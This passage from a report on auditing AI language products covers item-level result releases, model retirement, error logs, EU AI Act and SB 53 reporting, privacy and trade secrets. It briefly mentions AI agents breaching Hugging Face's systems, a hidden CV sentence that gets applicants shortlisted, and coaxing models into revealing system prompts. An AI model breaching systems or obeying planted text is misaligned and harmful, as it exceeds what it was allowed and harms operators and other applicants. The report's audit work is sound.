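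The audit followed rules its author had registered in advance. It drew 17 claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation, and dropped one because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 sources had released item-level outputs for the tasks its claim was based on. Three had released them for other tasks, and 13 had released none. No source had stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little for a numerical assessment.

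Singh does not call any of the claims false. By the formula above, 10 of the 11 assessable claims rested on enough items for a margin of two points, and whether the other did depends on how many items one assumes had changed. The claims may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them. Item-level outputs for a few thousand questions take up only a few megabytes, so it is hard to justify leaving them out because of the expense.

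Some developers and leaderboards had published item-level outputs for other models, which show changes that average scores do not. Across 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, the median share of items that changed between right and wrong was 12%, while the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but individual items still changed in 128 of them. In the most extreme of these, the compressed model wrongly answered 34 of 198 questions that the original had answered correctly, and correctly answered another 34 that the original had got wrong.

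These figures do not predict how much an update would change an AI scribe. Most of the comparisons involve volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023. In the 309 comparisons from one company's later releases, the median share of changed items was 4.8%. The questions were in English and mostly had multiple-choice or short answers, so the results are weak evidence about long medical notes.

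### What item-level results reveal about the test

Item-level results can also show that the test itself is faulty. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that these results should accompany published scores wherever law and ethics allow. The researchers built OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. It stores results from different sources in one format, which includes the original item, the form in which the model received it, the model's settings, its response and the score.

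One sign of a faulty test item is that strong models fail it as often as weak ones. To find such items, researchers calculated each item's discrimination, the correlation between models' scores on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. In MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, one item had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test were much more likely to get it right. Two other items had values near zero or below, and some of the stronger models did worse on them than weaker ones. An ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can cause this. MMLU-Pro, a later and harder version, had a smaller share of such items, but some remained even though experts had reviewed it.

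The researchers also looked for groups of items that models tend to get right or wrong together. One of their examples was Task 15 of bAbI, a test of simple deduction. In a typical item, the model is told which animals are afraid of which and that Emily is a wolf, and has to work out what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three groups, largely according to their correct answer. In one group, the answer to all 240 items was "sheep", and in another it was "wolf" for 326 of 329 items. A model that tends to guess "wolf", perhaps because many animals do fear wolves, could do well on that group without deducing anything, and the average score would not reveal this.

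Low discrimination is a reason to inspect an item, but the item may be sound. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and an unusual question may test a rare but important skill. The method also needs results from many systems. The MMLU analysis used 66 models, while an audit of speech recognisers might cover six.

Auditors who test only a few products can still inspect the items that every product gets wrong, or those where one product's answer differs from the answer key. In the test of tools for comparing US state laws, researchers who checked such differences found laws that the government's lawyers had missed.

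### Models that change or disappear

Providers of hosted models update and withdraw them, so saved outputs may be the only lasting evidence of what a model did. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) identified the models used in 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model (one whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated (marked for withdrawal). For 34.3%, at least one version had already been shut down, and for 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down.

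Retired models are also a problem in medical research. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. In about 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time of publication or planned to retire it within the next two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it were published after that. Providers can also retire the hosted models that scribe vendors build on, so a vendor may have to change its product soon after an audit.

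Readers often can't tell which version of a model a result describes. Dong and colleagues counted mentions of closed models and found that only 14% gave an exact version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" instead of "GPT-4o". Providers may also change a model without changing its name. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact version, much as clinical studies have to report a drug's lot number. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that also covers the platform, the cost, whether the model is still available, and how others could replicate the result once the model is retired.

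Saved outputs can let researchers check a study's conclusions even when they can't repeat the study, as Sarkar (2026) shows in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* Sarkar had ranked eight language models by how consistently they identified the structure of the same prompt on repeated attempts. Within ten weeks, the hosting service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody can rerun the study as designed. But Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and used them to re-examine the conclusions without new measurements. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of resampled datasets, while the apparent winner stayed first in only 68%. Of seven claims and assumptions in the original study, only one remained strongly supported.

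Sarkar suspected that a DeepSeek model had returned no results because the test software stopped waiting too soon, but the model had by then been retired, so there was no way to check. Saved outputs can settle disputes about scoring and statistics, but they cannot show how a system would have handled untested inputs.

All the models in that study had open weights, which anyone can download. If a hosting service drops such a model, anyone with a saved copy of the weights and enough computing power can still run it. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore recommend using open-weight models, and keeping the weights in a permanent archive, for work such as regulatory submissions. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds that what researchers can infer depends on how much they know about the model, yet they often give no reason for choosing a closed one.

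The language model's weights would not be enough to rerun an audit of an AI scribe, because a rerun requires the whole product. Often only the vendor can keep an unchanged copy of the audited version. A hospital could require the vendor to do so in its contract, for example for two years after an audit.

Once a version of the system is no longer available, nobody can rerun the test to expose doctored outputs. The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing hashes of the raw outputs on the day of the test, before anyone scores them. The hashes let readers confirm that nobody changed the files later, although they can't prove that the original outputs were genuine.

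Providers' terms may also limit what an auditor can publish, as they did for the notes in the August 2026 test of AI scribes. Auditors therefore have to check each product's terms and, if these are unclear, should ask before the test for written permission to publish. If the provider refuses, the audit report should disclose the refusal, because outsiders can then recompute the score from the auditor's labels but cannot dispute the labels.

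### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed two standard forms for the background that a reader needs to interpret a result.

| | Audit Card | Evaluation Card |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One audit and the people who did it | Published results for a model on a benchmark |
| Main fields | The auditors' expertise and background; what they tested and how; their access and resources; who chose and paid them; who reviewed the work | The benchmark's purpose, design and limitations; the model; the settings of the run; the score; who reported it |
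| Who fills it in | The auditor | Mostly software, from existing databases |
| Help with interpretation | The auditor's justifications, assumptions and limitations | Automatic warnings about missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single source and scores that may not be comparable |

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, checked 20 evaluation reports on general-purpose models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, for the information that an Audit Card requires. Only seven specified the evaluators' access or resources, such as time and computing power. Three described how the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and these details mostly concerned people hired for comparison with the model. None stated what would make its findings out of date. Only two of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for evaluators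 to disclose their access.

Many of the 20 reports came from the models' own developers, so they are weak evidence about independent audits of medical or legal products. The scores also measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that explained why it had no outside review would have received full marks for that field.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) applied their *Evaluation Cards* form to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers could not compare it with another party's.

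Developers' records were the least complete. For 180 pairs with results from both a developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may arise during collection, because the software takes many results from leaderboards and may miss a setting that appears only in a paper. The warning about conflicting scores is also crude, because it applies the same 5% threshold to every test, however small, and can flag differences that are due to chance.

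Neither card can replace item-level results. An auditor could honestly complete every field of an Audit Card after marking 20 wrong drugs as correct, and the card would not reveal the error. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that readers will find it hard to verify what auditors disclose. Even when an Evaluation Card shows no missing settings, a rerun may fail because the card checks only a few settings and the model may no longer exist. The card has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, but Reuel and colleagues found it empty throughout their collection.

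Item-level results can mislead without a card, too, since a reader can't tell from the scores whether the vendor chose the recordings.

### Cost, selective release and licences

Auditors don't have to run the system again to publish its outputs because, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out, the outputs already exist when the test is over. They still have to convert, check and upload the files, which they may say they don't have time to do. A small team could start with a plain table with one row per test item and add a full card later. Recordings of real patients take much more work, because someone has to remove identifying details first. In that case, the auditor may only be able to release labels and types of error.

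A vendor can also publish only its best results. If it tests an AI scribe on five sets of recordings and publishes complete item-level results for the best one, anyone could confirm that score, but it would still be misleading because the four worse results are missing. Hashes do not prevent this, since they cover only the files the vendor chose to list. A public plan that names every test set before the first run gives better protection, especially if the final report accounts for every run, including failures.

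A record of the code version behind each run can help readers check that the rules for interpreting the results existed before the results did. Bronder's logs include this version and flag any run with unrecorded changes to the code. The paper discloses one such run.

Readers should also be able to see later changes to the analysis. Singh left an earlier release online after correcting it and explains in the paper that the number of claims with too few test items went from one to five, then to four and back to one. A reader who saw only the final figure would not know how much it depended on Singh's reading of the rules.

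Auditors have good reasons to withhold some material, above all that developers could train on published test items. If an auditor holds back part of a test set, they should select it at random, as was done for the legal research questions. Otherwise readers can't assume that the published part is typical.

Licences may prevent an auditor from republishing test material that belongs to someone else. Singh kept the full texts of the audited sources private because several came without permission to republish. The public release gives each source's address, exact version and the hash of the saved copy, and includes a program for fetching the text. A speech auditor using recordings from a research archive could similarly list the file names and the start and end of each segment. Anyone with access to the archive could then rebuild the test, and others could still recompute the scores from the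 auditor's own labels.

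## What should error logs from systems in use record, and who should see them?

An error log is useful if each entry has enough detail for someone else to confirm the error. The log misses errors that nobody noticed, so a hospital or vendor that wants an error rate also has to check a random sample of the system's output. Logs from medical or asylum systems contain people's private words, so regulators and researchers should see more of these logs than the public does.

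### Four kinds of record

Organisations that use language systems learn about errors from several kinds of record, and each misses some.

| Record | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event log | Times, versions, inputs, outputs and crashes | Wrong output from a system that seemed to be working normally |
| User corrections | Differences between the system's draft and the version a person approved | Errors that the person overlooked |
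| Complaints | Errors that patients, applicants or clients noticed | Errors in documents they never see or cannot read |
| Serious-incident reports | Serious harm that someone connected to the system | Near misses, and harm that nobody traced to the system |

An automatic log is the most complete of these records but contains the least information about errors. If an AI scribe writes "hydralazine", a blood-pressure drug, when the doctor said "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, the log shows that the note was delivered on time but not that the drug is wrong. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* advises companies to record expected outputs and user changes as well as inputs and outputs. Recording the expected output takes the most work, because a person usually has to supply it.

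User corrections are easy to collect, since the scribe's software often holds both the draft and the signed note. But doctors also edit for style. If they change 40 notes in 100 and only five of the changes fix an error, the editing rate is a poor measure of accuracy. An unchanged note is just as ambiguous, because the doctor may have found it correct or may not have read it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of system events are not enough because many serious failures arise in how people delegate work to a system, oversee it and repair its mistakes. For a scribe, a fuller log might record whether the doctor opened the draft and how long they took to sign it. If a doctor signs a two-page note four seconds after it appears, that is good evidence that they didn't read it. A ten-minute delay is much weaker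 evidence that they did, because they may have been on the phone. Keeping such a log also means monitoring doctors, who may object or learn to leave notes open before signing.

### What an entry should contain

The entry below is invented, as is the product.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | ExampleScribe 4.2.1, cardiology template 7 |
| Time | Consultation on 14 September 2026 at 10:42; error found on 21 September |
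| Language or dialect | English; doctor with a Glasgow accent |
| Input reference | Recording 7F3A, from 6:12 to 6:19, held by the hospital |
| Output | "Start hydralazine 25 mg at night" |
| Correct output | "Start hydroxyzine 25 mg at night" |
| Error type | Wrong drug with a similar name; already present in the intermediate transcript |
| Severity | High: could cause dangerously low blood pressure |
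| How it was found | A pharmacist compared the note with the prescription |
| Consequence | None known; the patient received the right drug |
| Fix | Note corrected on 21 September; warning for this pair of names added in version 4.2.3; retest on 40 recordings found one further error |

Error logs should record severity and consequence in separate fields. This patient came to no harm because a pharmacist happened to compare two documents, but the same error could harm another patient. A hospital that ranked errors only by their consequences would put this one near the bottom.

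The input reference lets an authorised reviewer listen to the seven seconds in question without the log having to contain the patient's voice. It works only while the recording exists. If the vendor deletes audio after a week, the recording for the entry above would be gone by the day the pharmacist found the error, and no one could confirm the entry.

The field for fixes should include a retest. Meng (2026), in *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents*, proposes turning each confirmed failure into a test item for later versions, so that a company notices if the error returns. Meng's failure records also include the language, the test run, the score, the risk label and whether a person has reviewed the case.

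Meng's small pilot shows why error logs should record the language of each exchange. The pilot tested a digital receptionist at a financial institution with 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but on 14 of the questions the score differed between languages, by as much as nine points. An automatic judge had labelled some of the low-scoring answers "excellent". With 81 answers from one system, the pilot can't show how common such gaps are, but they couldn't be seen in a log that didn't record the language.

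### Why reports need a denominator

Suppose doctors use a scribe for 100,000 notes and report 50 errors, each in a different note. The vendor might advertise an error rate of 0.05%. But the number of reports depends on how often people notice and report errors as well as on how often errors occur:

R = N × e × d

R is the number of reports, N the number of notes, e the share of notes with an error, and d the share of those notes that someone reports. The 50 reports show only that e × d is 0.0005, and scribes with very different error rates could produce that result.

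| True error rate | Notes with an error | Share of them reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 10% |
| 3% | 3,000 | 1.7% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.5% |

A random check can distinguish between these possibilities. If clinicians compare 500 randomly chosen notes with the recordings and find errors in 15, the estimated rate is 3%, or about 3,000 of the 100,000 notes. Even if the true number were about 1,800, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, doctors would have reported only about one error in 36.

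Comparing the number of reports can therefore mislead a buyer. Suppose one hospital's AI scribe makes errors in 3% of notes and staff report 1% of those errors, which gives 30 reports per 100,000 notes. Another hospital's scribe makes errors in 1% of notes, but staff report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports, so the more accurate scribe gets more than three times as many. Adding a convenient "report an error" button may also increase reports without any change in accuracy, so vendors have a reason not to add one.

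Random checks usually miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 notes would appear about ten times in 100,000, but a random sample of 500 of those notes would have only a 5% chance of including one. If the error is as striking as the invented drug use that one patient found in her medical letter, someone may well report it. Hospitals therefore need reports to discover unusual failures and random samples to estimate how common errors are.

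Small groups need extra sampling. If 5% of consultations involve an interpreter, a random sample of 500 notes will include about 25 from those consultations. Even if none of those 25 notes contained an error, the error rate for interpreted consultations could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

A hospital could test the common defence that clinicians correct the scribe's mistakes by checking both the draft and the signed version of each sampled note. If 25 of 500 drafts contained an error and 15 of those errors remained in the signed notes, doctors caught 40% of the errors.

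The sample should come from all notes, before anyone knows which contain errors, and the hospital must choose it before the vendor deletes the audio. Checking 500 out of every 100,000 notes would mean keeping 0.5% of the recordings for longer. Patients might have to consent, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the report should state how many refused.

### Logging and incident reports under the EU AI Act

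Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Both have logging and reporting duties if the Act classes the system as high-risk.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
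| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and pass on serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three duties from August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and asylum, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

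artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for logs of remote biometric identification. For other systems, it requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications and help monitor the system in use. A vendor of hiring software could probably comply without logging the correct answers, but its log would then not show how many good applicants the software rejected.

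Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* page both give six months as the minimum period for keeping logs, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for an asylum case, where an appeal can take longer, or for a patient who discovers an old error when a new doctor reads the file. But data protection law forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most logs on schedule but keep any entry connected to a complaint, an appeal or a confirmed error until the case is over.

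The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

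The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for language products because a routine update could remove the version that made the error. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

Under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a wrong medical analysis can count as a serious incident even if it harms the patient only through a clinician's decision, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The case is similar to one in which a doctor signs a scribe's faulty note, so the draft weakens a vendor's argument that its scribe did not cause an injury because a doctor had signed the note.

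The draft came with a form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date it was detected and the date the "manufacturer" learned that it was reportable. Ordinary error logs could usefully record the same three dates, because the gaps between them show whether errors go unnoticed for months or whether a company knows about them and is slow to act.

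It is unclear who is currently bound by the reporting duty. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before the postponed dates only if their design changes significantly after those dates. Read literally, this also exempts them from Article 73, so the reporting duty that took effect in August 2026 might not yet cover any system on sale. However, Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* entry lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since then to AI in certain regulated products. A hospital that wants incident reports now should require them in its contract.

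Scribes and similar products may soon lose the exemption if replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so Germany's dialect software, in use since 2017, could operate without these duties until then if its design stays the same.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans under Article 72. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies gain flexibility, but buyers may find it harder to compare what two vendors monitor.

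### Medical devices and California's SB 53

EU medical device law, which is older than the AI Act, counts an incident as serious if it led, might have led or might lead to death or a serious deterioration in health. The AI Act covers only incidents that lead to harm. If the invented scribe were a medical device, its hydralazine error might be reportable under device law even though the patient was unharmed, but it would not be reportable under the AI Act.

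For AI that is a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while the medical device rules cover injuries. This avoids duplicate reports, but an AI scribe that is neither a medical device nor on the Act's list of high-risk uses could fall outside both schemes, even if it enters the wrong drug in a patient's record.

In the United States, device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes these reports in a searchable database, MAUDE, with some details removed. Doctors and journalists can read individual cases involving a named product. The FDA warns that the reports cannot be used to determine how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the number of uses is unknown. A public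 database of scribe errors would have the same problem, but it would still let a hospital see what kinds of mistakes others had found.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. According to the text published by CounselStack, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

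The law defines these incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues say they centre on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did not trigger mandatory reporting. A wrong drug in one patient's note falls much further below the threshold, and the company that sold the scribe would usually not be a frontier developer anyway.

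Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page. Readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed, but probably not which models were involved.

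### Public collections and flaw reports

Public collections of AI incidents fill some of these gaps, but they depend heavily on the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event and uses AI to summarise and label them. RealHarm, a 2025 dataset from Le Jeune and colleagues, contains problematic conversations with language-model applications, also drawn from publicly reported cases. Such collections are useful for designing tests because they record real failures. They are little help in estimating how often failures occur, because a chatbot that insults a customer is more newsworthy than an AI scribe that omits a patient's symptom.

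The OECD monitor's page on the Ontario audit, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, shows what automatic labelling can get wrong. It classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than a hazard, and lists physical injury among the types of harm. But the errors the Auditor General counted were in notes of simulated consultations, so they couldn't have injured a patient. The page also combines findings about 20 products in one entry, so counting entries would greatly understate the number of faulty scribes. It carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

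The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align EU incident reports with the OECD's monitor and its common reporting framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Shared categories would make it easier to combine reports from different countries, but incidents that nobody reported would still be missing.

A flaw report describes a fault found in a system, whether or not the fault has harmed anyone. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for such reports modelled on how security researchers disclose software vulnerabilities. Outsiders would submit a standard form, and AI companies would run disclosure programmes that protect good-faith testers from legal action. A coordinating body would pass each report to every company whose product might share the flaw.

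Coordination would be especially valuable for language systems because many products use the same models. If a pharmacist finds that a speech recogniser confuses two drug names, five scribe vendors that use it may need to know. The approach works less well for error rates that differ between groups of speakers. One bad transcript can't show that a recogniser works badly for speakers with a Glasgow accent, so the reporter would need to test a sample of speakers, which is close to doing an audit.

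### Privacy and access

A log entry about a medical note may contain a diagnosis, and one about an asylum interview may describe torture or name relatives who still live in danger. Removing names often isn't enough. In a region of a million people, about one in 80 is 47 years old, half of those are women, and one person in 10,000 might have a particular rare disease. The expected number of 47-year-old women with the disease is

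1,000,000 × 1/80 × 1/2 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.6

An entry that gives only her age, sex, region and diagnosis may therefore identify one person. In an asylum statement, the name of a village and the date of an attack could also identify the applicant, and the reader might be someone the applicant fled from. Recordings are even harder to anonymise because friends and relatives can recognise a voice.

| Form of access | What it lets others check | Main weakness |
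|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Trends, and differences between products if it names them | Readers must trust the labels behind the totals |
| Public sample with identifying details removed | Whether individual labels are right | Someone may still identify a person, and nobody can recall the files |
| Secure access for approved researchers | Labels, causes and differences between groups | It is slow, and whoever grants access may exclude critics |
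| Access for regulators only | Potentially everything, including the original recordings | The public cannot tell whether the regulator has looked |

Brundage and colleagues suggest giving outsiders summarised or redacted reports of audits of frontier companies, and giving full reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. Researchers also need access to the error logs of medical and asylum systems, because a regulator may lack the staff to read thousands of entries or the expertise to judge a dialect. Publishing a sample of the logs is easier to justify for legal research tools, whose answers often concern published law, as long as the questions reveal nothing about clients.

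Every vendor could publish a summary with little risk to privacy. It should include the product name and version, the number of uses and reports, the size of the random sample, and the errors found in that sample by type and severity. Results broken down by group need more care, because an entry such as "one error among three Pashto speakers" could identify someone. Publishers often suppress very small counts for this reason, but small groups may also have the highest error rates. The publisher can combine several quarters until the numbers are large enough to publish, and researchers with secure access can examine the group in the meantime.

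EU law makes it harder to share some of the data needed for such comparisons. The Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect bias when other data is not enough. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not let other parties access it. A vendor that relies on this permission to compare error rates by ethnicity therefore cannot give the underlying records to an outside auditor. It could share the totals, or the auditor could collect new data from volunteers.

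People should also be able to see entries about themselves. The patient in the invented example needs to know that her record briefly listed the wrong drug, in case another clinic received a copy before the correction. An asylum applicant needs the system's output and the recording in time to challenge them. Article 26 will require deployers of systems listed in Annex III to tell people when such a system makes or assists in a decision about them, but people can't tell from that notice alone whether the system made a mistake.

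## What may companies keep confidential?

A company that sells a language system may keep almost everything about it private unless a law, a court or a contract requires disclosure. Trade secret law matters when the company objects to disclosing information that somebody has a right to, or when it wants to stop others from using what they have learned. The company's trade secret claim is usually strongest for a model's weights and weakest for the error rate of a product on sale.

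### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also of 2016, sets a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the information. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

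Both laws allow people to work out a secret for themselves and to study or test a product they have lawfully obtained, although in the EU a valid contract can forbid such study or testing. An auditor who buys an AI scribe, plays it 500 recordings and counts 15 wrong drugs has measured a 3% error rate independently. The vendor's internal test report could still be a trade secret, even if it contains the same figure.

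| Material | How well it fits the definition | What can weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very well, since anyone with a copy could run the model | The vendor uses a model that anyone can download |
| Training data | Well for private recordings and for the way the company selected and combined its sources | Much of the data is public |
| System prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model) | Fairly well while it stays hidden | Users can often coax the model into repeating it |
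| Outputs on test items | Poorly for a product on sale, better for an unreleased one | Customers see similar outputs every day |
| Error rates | Arguably for internal results, poorly for an outsider's measurements | A rival can't build a better product from a percentage |
| Error logs | Well for causes and attempted fixes, poorly for the errors themselves | Users saw many of the errors first |

It is unclear whether coaxing a model into revealing its system prompt counts as a proper means of learning it. OpenEvidence, which sells a medical question-answering tool, sued a competitor in 2025 for allegedly attempting this. An auditor who only wants to know how often a product errs doesn't need the prompt and can avoid the problem.

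Error logs are best divided by column, with some columns published and others kept confidential. US law can protect knowledge of what does not work, which may include a vendor's record of three failed attempts to stop an AI scribe from confusing hydralazine with hydroxyzine. That record could save a rival months of work, but knowing only that the scribe confused the two drugs would not. The vendor could publish the wrong word, the right word and the severity of the error, subject to the patient's privacy, while keeping its analysis of the cause and its failed fixes confidential.

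A company has a real secret to protect if a competitor could use the information to build a better product. Secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation when the information is mainly useful to customers deciding whether to buy. The overall rate from Thomson Reuters' unpublished tests of its legal tools is the second kind of information, but the test questions might not be, since some could come from clients. A lawyer could still argue that an unflattering error rate meets the legal definition of a trade secret, especially in the EU, where the Directive's preamble mentions harm to a company's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value.

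### The case for secrecy

Companies worry that people could copy a model without seeing its weights. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders with ordinary access to a model's programming interface can infer some of its characteristics, extract training data or distil the model, which means training another one to imitate its outputs. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a chatbot called Alpaca on 52,000 outputs from an OpenAI model. An auditor who publishes 500 medical notes provides about a hundredth as many examples, and a rival could generate more by buying a subscription. Companies have a stronger case for withholding word probabilities and detailed records of a model's reasoning, which can be more useful for training an imitation than the finished text.

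Extraction can also harm patients. If a vendor trained its scribe on real consultations, the model may have memorised some of them. Someone with a copy of the weights could search for them indefinitely, because the vendor could not take the copy back. This is a strong reason not to publish such a model, and a good reason to let an auditor check whether it repeats patients' words.

Security can justify a delay in publishing a fault. An auditor who discovers that a hidden sentence in a CV gets any applicant shortlisted should tell the vendor first and allow time for a repair, because other applicants could use the trick. Security doesn't justify a delay when a medical transcription tool gets a drug name wrong, because nobody can exploit that fault and doctors need to know about it to watch for it.

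Companies also complain about publicity for versions they no longer sell, as came up with Ontario's scribes. The complaint is fair if a headline implies that an old result describes the current product, but a vendor that doesn't give its product a version number has less reason to complain.

Evaluators who work inside a company create a further risk because they remember what they see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared these evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. According to one of Reuters' sources, an outsider judging a model's risk may need the information a company most wants to protect.

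### The case for disclosure

People affected by a system cannot properly contest its results unless they can examine it. Asylum applicants face this problem when results from Germany's dialect software contradict their accounts.

Keeping error rates secret can make products worse as well as harder to choose between. A clinic choosing among Ontario's 20 approved scribes can compare prices and note templates, but not accuracy. A vendor that spends more to get drug names right then has trouble charging for the improvement, and a careless competitor can make the same promises.

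These arguments support publishing results but not every underlying file. Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure alone cannot establish whether the leading AI companies deserve trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose that independent auditors see more than they publish. Companies already share secrets in this way with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, under controlled terms.

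When an auditor reviews evidence confidentially, readers have to trust the auditor's account of it. That may be the best arrangement available for training records or security controls. But it is a poor reason to withhold an AI scribe's measured error rate, because the rate reveals little about how the product works and a hospital can understand it without an expert's help.

### How courts have balanced the interests

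The leading European judgment arose from an Austrian mobile operator's refusal to give a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The customer asked how the agency had reached that result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

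In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

A company that regards the information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that national law may not automatically exclude access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, as an Austrian provision generally did.

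The judgment can apply to language systems, but only when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. A hiring tool's score would plausibly qualify if recruiters reject almost everyone below a certain number. Whether the dialect software qualifies is less clear, because its influence on asylum decisions is unknown.

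An AI scribe's note probably falls outside the ruling because the note is a record, not a decision. The patient can still use the general right of access to personal data to ask the hospital for copies of the note and any recording it still holds. These copies would not show how often the scribe makes mistakes in other patients' notes.

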